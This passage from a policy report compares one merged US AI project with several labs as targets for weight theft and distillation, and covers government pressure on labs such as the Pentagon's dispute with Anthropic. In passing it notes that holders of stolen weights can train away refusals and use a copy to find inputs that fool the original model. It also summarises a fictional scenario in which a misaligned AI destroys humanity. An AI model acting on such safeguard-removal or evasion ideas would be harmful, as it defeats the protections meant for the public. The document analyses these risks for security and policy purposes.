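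Holloway's figures make the claim about manpower doubtful. The Soviet project involved more than 600,000 people in 1951, and he says it pursued every route to a bomb, as the Americans had. About a third of those people were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, so the total is not directly comparable with the Manhattan Project's. But the Soviet Union still needed an enormous industrial effort, even though it knew the design.

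### Losses at the National Security Agency

Decades later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) also lost secrets, although it was a permanent agency with much more experience of secrecy. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor's employee who had worked as a system administrator for the NSA, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents about its surveillance. He said that he wanted the public to know what the agency was doing. System administrators are a particular danger because they can often reach files that ordinary staff cannot see.

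Anne Neuberger, who became the NSA's chief risk officer after the disclosures, told Tschirhart and Stockton that the agency had to recognise that trusted insiders could be threats. Under her guidance, the NSA required two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks and decisions about sensitive data. It also monitored its staff for unusual behaviour and ran independent audits.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools. Nobody has publicly established how the group got them, and many of the files dated from 2013 or earlier, so the theft may have happened before the new rules took effect. But that same month, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another contractor employee, who had been taking secret files home for about twenty years and had continued through three years of tighter monitoring. Prosecutors did not accuse him of giving the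 files to anyone.

One of the published tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool, but many organisations did not install it in time. In May, attackers whom the American and British governments later linked to North Korea used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The attackers did not need the skill to break into the NSA or find the flaw themselves. A stolen list of unpatched flaws found by an AI lab could arm other attackers in the same way.

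Two-person approval makes it harder for one employee to copy a large store of files, so it helps protect model weights. It would have done much less to stop Fuchs, who could remember or write down what he learned in his ordinary work. Employees at AI labs could take algorithmic insights in the same way.

### Famous breaches and secrets that held

These cases disprove the claim that a project is secure just because the state runs it and guards it closely. They are weak evidence of how often such projects leak, because people remember them partly for the leaks. Suppose spies seriously damage 4 out of 20 secret programmes, and historians write books about all 4 but only 2 of the others. Someone who read all the books would conclude that spies seriously damage two-thirds of secret programmes, when the true figure is one-fifth.

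Breaches that nobody notices can make security look better than it is. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that Manhattan Project investigators handled more than 1,500 cases of people passing on classified information, mostly by accident, and about 100 of suspected espionage. The investigators believed they had coped well, and according to the project's internal history, written in 1944, prompt action had kept any substantial amount of information from getting out (Aftergood, *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, 2014).

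American codebreakers exposed several of the spies only after the war, by decrypting old Soviet messages in a programme called Venona. George Koval, whom Soviet military intelligence had trained before he joined the project, became widely known in 2007, when Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous medal. According to Gibson (2025), in *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*, declassified files revealed a fourth spy at Los Alamos, the army technician Oscar Seborer, in 2019. Soviet agents had told Moscow about Venona itself in the late 1940s, although the US government kept it classified until 1995.

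The Joint Committee thought that the Manhattan Project had largely concealed its work from Germany and Japan. Neither country had nearly as many sympathisers among the project's scientists as the Soviet Union did, so the staff's loyalties may have contributed as much to this apparent success as the guards did.

The design of the hydrogen bomb is a better test, because the Soviet Union badly wanted it. American physicists found the workable design in early 1951, when Fuchs was already in prison. Holloway reports in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the ideas Fuchs had passed on earlier did not lead to a workable bomb, and that Soviet scientists kept trying to make one of them work until early 1954. A 1995 review of a book by Holloway in The New York Review of Books says he found no evidence of later leaks about the hydrogen bomb. In November 1955, the leaders of the Soviet project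 wrote to the government about testing their own version and said they did not know whether the Americans had thought of the same idea.

The hydrogen bomb design, which the Soviet Union did not steal, is the best evidence here in favour of a single well-guarded project. Los Alamos was still the centre of the American work, and by then the FBI was investigating staff. But Soviet scientists worked out the design for themselves within about three years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, built to a stolen design, four years after the Americans tested theirs, and its first full hydrogen bomb three years after the American one. It had more uranium and a stronger nuclear industry by the 1950s, so the comparison does not prove that the theft was useless, but keeping the design secret clearly did not guarantee a longer lead.

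Spreading secrets among many firms has not kept them safe either. Rosenberg, who recruited Greenglass, also gave the Soviet Union a model of the proximity fuze, which sets off a shell near its target. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the engineer Morton Sobell stole information from his employer, General Electric, for the same spy ring. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to helping hackers steal data on military aircraft from American defence contractors. These cases cannot show whether central or scattered projects leak more, because nobody knows how many thefts went unnoticed.

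### How an AI project would differ

Soviet spies could steal instructions for making a bomb, but not the plutonium. A model's weights are the finished product, so a thief with enough chips could catch up in days or weeks instead of years. But Fuchs's courier could carry his papers by hand, whereas the weights are such a large file that limits on outgoing data can make them slow to steal.

It would also be harder to keep secrets from AI staff. Many Manhattan Project workers did not know that they were helping to build a bomb, and most lacked the training to explain the main secrets to a foreign power. A much larger share of an AI lab's researchers could understand a method they overheard. They might also have motives that mattered less in the 1940s, such as money from a rival or the belief that everyone should be able to use powerful models.

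AI researchers also often move between companies. A merger would leave them fewer places to go, but members of an allied project could still take their knowledge home, as Fuchs did. He returned to Britain in 1946 and became head of theoretical physics at its main atomic laboratory. In 1948 he was still sending Moscow what he had learned at Los Alamos about the hydrogen bomb.

Unlike the army, which never sold access to the atomic bomb, AI companies let millions of people use their models. Tschirhart and Stockton note that researchers have extracted parts of one of OpenAI's models just by sending it queries. Rivals can also use distillation, training their own model on the answers of a better one. A state project could prevent both by keeping its models to itself, but it would lose the revenue from selling access and, as with Mythos, give rivals more reason to steal the models.

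## What a successful theft would change

The fourth premise of the argument from concentration is that one loss does more harm when nobody else has comparable AI. If this holds for theft, a single project could suffer fewer thefts than several labs and the total harm could still be greater. Whether the premise holds depends on what a thief can do with a stolen model and how far behind the thief was before taking it.

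### What a thief can do with the weights

A thief with enough chips can run a stolen model almost at once. The separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers stay on the owner's servers. The model will still refuse some requests because its developers trained it to, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, noted in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that people can bypass the safeguards of any open-weight model they host themselves. The same would be true of a stolen model.

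CAISI's results give some idea of what a thief would have gained by stealing Anthropic's Mythos Preview in the middle of 2026. CAISI ran the model with its outer safeguards switched off, much as a thief would. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. On a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Mythos scored 57 percent. On a test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos scored 80 percent. Both models scored 95 percent or more on competition mathematics, so a thief would have gained almost nothing in that area.

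A thief can also use a stolen model to train its own models. The stolen model can write training examples, grade the other models' outputs, and show the step-by-step reasoning that American companies hide from customers. Because the copy shares the original's weaknesses, the thief can also use it to find inputs that trick both, then use them against the original, which might by then be guarding the owner's networks.

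### What limits the thief

The main limit on using a stolen model is chips. Mythos is rumoured to have about 10 trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers), according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026). At one byte each, they would fill 10 terabytes, and just holding them in memory would take about 125 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A criminal gang could rent that many, but a state that wanted thousands of copies working on AI research would need many large data centres.

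Know-how matters less than compute, though the thief still needs engineers who can spread a model over many chips and rebuild the software that lets it use other programs. In *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, from early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discussed the delay this work would cause. He thought compute would matter more, since the stolen AI could help the thief adapt to it faster.

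A stolen model would also become outdated. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a copy that the thief could not improve would fall behind in about seven months by as much as OpenAI's GPT-5 trails GPT-5.5, which is about 8 points.

A thief with chips would keep improving the model, but more slowly than an owner with more chips. Suppose the thief progresses at half the owner's speed. A year after the theft, the thief has made half as much progress as the owner and would need another year to reach the owner's current position, so the owner has rebuilt a one-year lead. At that rate, the owner would regain a six-month lead after six months and a two-year lead after two years, as long as the thief could not steal again.

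### How far behind China is

A common estimate puts China about seven months behind the United States. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* gives this figure, which matches Epoch AI's average for the period since 2023, when the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The article also gives shares of the world's high-end AI compute, from a Federal Reserve analysis of October 2025, of 74 percent for the United States and 14 percent for China.

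Estimates made during 2026 vary almost as widely. In April, CAISI found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In June, GLM-5.2 roughly matched an American model six months older in overall ability, and one four months older in cyber skills. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead of six to 12 months that American officials had been relying on might have vanished. But British and American government testers soon reported, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the latest frontier models.

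In October, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the gap between Chinese and American AI at two to three months in the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The same article cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models performed only 3 percent worse than American ones, though that percentage can't be converted directly into months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation might widen the gap to nine months.

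Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. On an index that gives a lot of weight to short coding tasks, scaling01 put Kimi K3 only about a month and a half behind. On Epoch AI's index, which adjusts for the difficulty of each test, the gap was four to five months. Both figures count back to when American models first reached Kimi K3's level. scaling01 also estimated how long the leading Chinese labs would need to match Mythos Preview, and arrived at eight to nine months from April, or around the end of December 2026. The lead, as defined here, is this time needed to catch up, and a theft would erase it.

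These estimates and the earlier ones leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. But in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos told Axios that it would be arrogant for Americans to assume that Chinese labs had no unreleased models better than their public ones.

The measured gap also reflects past copying. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese labs achieve with their own chips, data and researchers from what they get through smuggled chips, distillation and spying. A rival that couldn't smuggle chips, distill models or spy would be further behind than any published figure suggests.

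Estimates of compute differ mostly in what they count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips made in China. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* put Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent, but that figure left out smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. Smuggled chips may be about a third of China's total, though Epoch AI's estimates of their number range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Federal Reserve staff (2026) warn that their figures for China are lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. None of these sources gives China a fifth of the American total.

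The US lead in AI chips may be growing. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. In January, people at Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said publicly that they had little chance of catching up. But Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) quotes an analyst who suspected them of lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's chips.

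A thief short of chips would be at a greater disadvantage against a merged project than against one of several separate labs. If China devoted its 10 percent of the world's compute to a stolen model, a merged project with America's entire 72 percent would have about seven times as much. If three labs split the American share equally, each would have 24 percent, a little over twice as much as China.

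### The expected loss in two worlds

Suppose that a single project would be 24 months ahead of its nearest foreign rival, while three separate labs would each be six months ahead. A rival that steals the best model catches up immediately. If the single project and each of the three labs have a 20 percent chance of being robbed, the chance of at least one theft from the three labs is 49 percent, as calculated earlier. The expected loss of lead is 0.20 × 24, or 4.8 months, for the single project and 0.49 × 6, or 2.9 months, for the three labs. Merging the labs into one project therefore cuts the chance of a theft by more than half but raises the expected loss by almost two-thirds.

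All these numbers are invented, and fairly small changes to them reverse the result.

| Assumption | Single project's expected loss | Three labs' expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.8 months | 2.9 months |
| The single project's lead is 12 months | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| The single project's risk is 10 percent | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| The thief has the chips to exploit only 12 months' worth of progress | 2.4 | 2.9 |
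| The three labs are also 24 months ahead | 4.8 | 11.7 |
| A thief who can rob one lab can rob all three | 4.8 | 1.2 |

The fifth row matters most, because the single project does worse in the original example only if the merger itself lengthens the lead. With a risk of 20 percent, the merged project's lead would have to be more than about 15 months, two and a half times the separate labs' lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) suggests that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months without a merger, by enforcing its chip controls better and disrupting distillation. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from both policies, so its estimate may be optimistic. But if it is right, three separate labs could have nearly as much to lose from a theft as a merged project, and there would be more chances for a theft to happen.

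The calculation also includes only the lead lost to theft. On average, the single project would keep 19.2 months of its lead, while the three labs would keep only 3.1. The chance of having no lead left is 20 percent for the single project and 49 percent for the three labs. A government that wants a lead so that it can spend time on safety should therefore prefer the single project, even though its expected loss is larger. The example supports the fourth premise only if losing a long lead is worse than never having had one, for instance because the owner has come to depend on it.

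### After the theft

A monopolist might well come to depend on its lead. With a two-year lead, it could spend a year testing a dangerous model before using it. If a foreign state stole the model, the monopolist would be in a two-sided race. If nobody noticed the theft, it might continue its year of testing while the other side pressed ahead. Three labs with a six-month lead would already have little time for caution, so one more competitor would change their plans less.

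*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, describes such a race. Early in 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2, the best model of the fictional American company OpenBrain. China has already combined its AI research into one national project, which starts using the stolen model. The White House responds with cyberattacks on the Chinese project and tighter security at OpenBrain. China falls behind again because it has fewer chips, but only by about two months. When OpenBrain's researchers find signs that a much more capable model is misaligned, the people in charge know that they could lose the lead if they pause.

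In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain carries on and its AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, OpenBrain slows down, and the government moves other American companies' chips to it to keep it ahead of China. The scenario is fiction, so it is weak evidence of how likely any of this is. But it shows how a theft could do most of its damage months later, by making a sensible pause look too risky. The second ending relies on a partial merger, so Kokotajlo and his co-authors evidently do not see concentration only as a danger.

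A criminal or terrorist group would have too few chips to join a race, and would probably use the stolen model for attacks. If the model were good at hacking, only the single project would have a comparable system for finding and fixing the same software flaws. That could be enough for defence if the project shared its tools. Anthropic reports that the makers of Firefox, who were among the selected organisations with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But hospitals and banks without access would have only weaker tools to defend against a frontier model. If several companies were selling access to comparable models, more hospitals and banks would already have good tools.

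This advantage of the diffused world depends on whether defenders using AI can stop attacks made with a stolen model. They often can in computer security, where a patch closes a flaw for everyone who installs it. They may not be able to if the group uses the model to make a disease that spreads faster than anyone can produce a vaccine. Extra defenders would then help little, and it would matter much more that thefts are more frequent with three labs than with one.

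In a diffused world, where several actors already hold frontier AI, a theft by another state mostly adds one more. Like the existing holders, the thief cannot dictate to the others. The theft could still do serious harm if the thief were much more reckless than the rest.

### Whether theft could restore a balance

If one project could dominate everyone else, a theft might make the world safer, because a rival with a copy could defend itself and would have less reason to attack the project in desperation. Theodore Hall gave roughly this reason for helping the Soviet Union get the atomic bomb. The argument is stronger if a small group has captured the project, because the stolen copy might then be the only comparable system that group did not control.

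Greenblatt expects theft to leave the United States and China with similar models, though he does not recommend it. He thinks American labs will have weak security when their models first make AI research about ten times faster, and somewhat better security when models surpass top human experts. He expects China to steal models at both stages. He thinks security will probably be good enough to prevent theft only later, when systems are vastly superhuman. If a Chinese company took the lead and kept its weights private, he expects the United States would steal them. The main remaining difference between the two countries would then be in chips. If he is right, a 24-month lead in models would not last long enough to make anyone dominant, though a sevenfold lead in chips might.

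That difference in chips casts doubt on the idea of balance. A few nuclear weapons can deter a country that has thousands, but nobody knows whether a few thousand copies of an AI system could deter a country running millions. One commenter on Greenblatt's post asked who would win if both sides had the same AI, but one had ten times the compute and the other had five times the drones. The commenter also pointed out that a nuclear stockpile costs money to maintain, whereas AI and chips earn money and help produce better AI. Two equal powers would therefore have more reason to keep racing with AI than with nuclear weapons. Anthropic argues that companies in a close race would feel pressure to skip safety testing, and that governments would hesitate to regulate them.

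A thief can use a stolen model to deter the owner only if the owner knows about the theft, but a thief who reveals it will probably lose access to the owner's network and to the next model. The thief could also lose the copy to someone else, so more than two parties might end up with the model. Mutual deterrence also wouldn't protect people from their own governments, since two governments with captured AI projects could deter each other and still rule their own citizens unopposed.

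### What distillation took from several labs at once

Chinese companies have already obtained part of what the weights contain without stealing the weights themselves. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had run large distillation campaigns since late 2024. Some developers distil with permission, but the agencies said these campaigns used fraudulent accounts and middlemen who disguised where requests came from. This report's definition of theft includes gaining access that way, although the legal position is less clear.

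The campaigns drew on models from several American developers at once. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies said DeepSeek had targeted Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok. They said Moonshot had collected millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT, and Z.ai had collected billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from the same two families. The agencies called distillation the core of how these companies build their models. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not say it had directed them. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's progress. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted technique.

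Anthropic reported in February that three of the companies used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate that these exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. By comparison, DeepSeek used only about 6.4 billion tokens in the stage of training where its R1 model learned to imitate good answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

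How much this improved the Chinese models is uncertain. Measuring it directly would require training the same large model with and without the distilled data, which CNAS says would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A researcher at the AI company Zyphra argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled data mostly gives a model a good start, and that the big improvements come later, when the model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. Chinese experts could write similar data, but at greater cost. CNAS replies in effect that distillation also helps in the later stage, because a strong American model can grade work too complicated for a simple check. CNAS also doubts that competitive companies would put so much effort into distillation if it were not worthwhile.

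A single American project would have had some advantages against these campaigns. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* quotes the agencies as saying that the Chinese companies spread their requests over many providers "to avoid single-point detection". If each provider noticed only campaigns larger than 5 million exchanges, a distiller could take 15 million unnoticed from three providers but only 5 million from one. The distillers also tried to copy each American model's best features, and a single project would have given them fewer models to choose from.

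But three labs that pooled their records would notice the same campaign at 5 million exchanges, and the agencies recommended such sharing. Merging only the labs would leave a gap, because customers often reach models through cloud companies. CNAS notes that Amazon's cloud service promises not to show developers the customers' requests or the models' answers. A merged project that sold its models through such a service would not see those requests either.

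Selling less access to models would have done more to limit distillation. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, and by July the White House was accusing Moonshot of trying to copy the model's capabilities. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* reports that many people expected delayed or limited releases of American models to end large-scale distillation. Separate labs could also restrict access, but a lab that did so alone would lose customers to the others. A single project would not face that risk, so it probably would have lost less to distillation, though fewer customers could have used its models for their own defence.

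But, as with Mythos, restricting access would also have given rivals more reason to steal the weights. Suppose that restricting access lengthens a project's lead from six months to nine, but raises the chance of a theft from 20 to 30 percent. The expected loss to theft rises from 1.2 months to 2.7, but the expected remaining lead also rises, from 4.8 months to 6.3, so the restriction is still worthwhile. It would no longer be worthwhile if the chance of a theft rose above 47 percent.

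## Government compulsion and part-ownership of AI companies

A government can often use the law to get what it wants from an AI company on its own territory, without espionage or military force. Taking over the whole company against its will would be seizure, but officials also have milder methods. In 2026 the US government used or threatened several of these against the leading labs. How well they work depends partly on whether the government has another supplier.

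### Legal routes to control

| Route | Legal authority in the United States | What the government would get | What it would not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure through contracts | Freedom to choose suppliers, and laws for excluding risky ones | Use of the models on its own terms, if the company gives in | Anything, if the company refuses |
| Compulsory orders | Defense Production Act | Priority access, and perhaps use without the company's restrictions | Ownership of the company or command of its research |
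| Control over release | Export controls, plus a voluntary review | Power to delay or stop a release | Any right to use the model itself |
| Shares with votes | Probably a new act of Congress | Votes, profits and perhaps board seats | Daily control, unless the stake is very large |
| Nationalisation | A new act of Congress, with compensation | Weights, chips, buildings and authority over release | Staff who resign |

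The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, is the hardest of these to interpret. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that officials routinely use it to put the government's orders ahead of other customers'. The Act also lets the president force a company to accept a contract, and lets him allocate goods and services on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the 1950s, so nobody knows how broadly courts would interpret it. As of February 2026, when Rozenshtein was writing, Congress had extended the Act only through that September.

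An AI company's legal position depends largely on whether an order demands an existing product or a new one. If the government ordered Anthropic to supply its model Claude without the usual contract restrictions, officials could argue that they wanted the same model on different terms, and Anthropic could reply that it sells no such product. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording slightly favours the government here. An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product and the company might have a free-speech objection. But defying an order is a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and go to court at once. The government may therefore be able to get what it wants by credibly threatening to issue an order.

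Government control over the release of AI models grew quickly in the summer of 2026. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that on 2 June President Trump signed an order asking companies to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review before release. Later that month, however, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the commerce secretary reportedly warned OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, not to release the model without approval. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* adds that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline worldwide for most of June under the first American export controls placed on an AI model. Such controls can stop a company from earning money on its best product, though they don't give the government access to the model's weights.

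Nationalisation would need the strongest legal basis. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but allowed other sensitive work, including offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon did not treat the two limits as a security problem at the time, and it gave Anthropic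 a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include similar wording in every AI contract it signed. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

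Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He thought frontier AI was not yet reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. He also objected to surveillance that the law already permits, so a promise to stay within the law did not answer his concern. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

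The Pentagon worried that a supplier might fail it during an operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions to their limits if the Pentagon called them in real time, which he took as a demand to approve operations.

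Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without its restrictions. Amodei said these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as dangerous and the other as essential. He refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider.

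The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea of a compulsory order. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

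### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. One, section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers manipulation by "any person".

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the section 3252 designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, had given it no proper chance to respond, and had misused the statute. She noted that the same limits had been in place for two years without causing alarm, and that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic had a secret way into deployed models. The evidence showed that the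 company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend that designation, weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage military technology during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that it was enough that Anthropic shaped what Claude would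 do, because the law does not require a bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no hidden switch, but said that the company trains its restrictions into each new version and the military cannot use old versions forever. They also found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deception and sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, similarly argues that the ruling turns a protection against foreign spying into a way to coerce contractors.

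On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, claiming that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse thinks it will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon and its contractors have to keep Claude out of the department's systems.

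The best argument for the government holds even if Anthropic is not hostile. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he says that a company embedded in military systems cannot also keep a "private veto" over lawful operations, because voters can hold officials, but not a supplier, to account for a war. This is a good reason to replace Anthropic, but a much weaker one to forbid military contractors from dealing with it on unrelated work, as Hegseth first tried to do.

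Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to compulsion, saying Congress had not passed the Defense Production Act to help Trump and Hegseth "extort American companies" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026). Rozenshtein would prefer Congress itself to set the rules for military AI. That would also address much of Thayer's concern, because elected lawmakers would then be the ones restricting the military.

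### Proposals for a public stake

While the lawsuits continued, politicians of both parties began to discuss partial public ownership of the labs. On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. As a one-time tax, the largest AI companies would give 50 percent of their stock to a public fund, which would have voting rights and seats on their boards. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year. On 5 June Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that this would make the public a partner in the AI revolution.

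Altman had privately suggested a government stake in early 2025. His 2026 proposal, first reported by the Financial Times, would have every leading American lab give 5 percent of its shares to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil wealth. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. No other lab had indicated that it would join.

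In early July, Altman's talks with officials were still conceptual. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* notes that the government took its 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel under an existing subsidy law, but that a deal with the AI labs would probably need an act of Congress. Congress has passed neither Altman's plan nor Sanders's bill.

Sanders mainly argues that it is only fair for everyone to benefit from the trillions of dollars that AI creates. Ackerman is more concerned with who should rule. In November, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he called nationalisation a question of sovereignty and said that the owners should get nothing for their companies. He wants to use the Defense Production Act to do this, but none of the powers Rozenshtein describes would transfer a company to the state, and taking one without payment would face an obvious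 constitutional challenge.

Opponents include David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who said that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way and could end in Chinese-style social control. The R Street Institute recommends broad taxes or general regulations instead. Part-ownership could also become a hidden bailout, because the public would share in losses as well as profits. Lichtenberg cites internal documents in which OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026.

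A stake would also give the government a financial interest in decisions it is supposed to judge impartially. If delaying a dangerous model cut OpenAI's value by 1 percent, a public fund with 5 percent of the shares would lose about $430 million, and one with 50 percent would lose $4.3 billion.

The two plans differ more in control than in money. With 5 percent of the votes, the government could rarely decide anything. With half the votes at every large AI company, Sanders's fund could block almost any decision and, with a few allies, make decisions itself. The labs would still have separate networks and separate copies of their models, so a thief would face the same targets. But whoever directed the fund's votes could influence all the labs together, which would recreate much of a merger's danger of capture. Having an independent board cast the votes, or letting citizens cast them directly,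 would reduce this danger.

### How rivals affect the power to refuse

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. He was largely right. Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) describes Anthropic as the last of its peers not supplying a new military network. Because Anthropic refused, the Pentagon lost one supplier and had some trouble replacing it, but it could still seek the same uses from other companies.

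Just as a thief needs only one copy, a government that wants AI for a dubious purpose needs only one willing company. If four labs each had an independent 30 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse is 0.3⁴, or less than 1 percent. A single project with the same chance of refusing would refuse 30 percent of the time, and the government would then have no other developer to ask. On this reading, a merger could make a developer's conscience matter much more.

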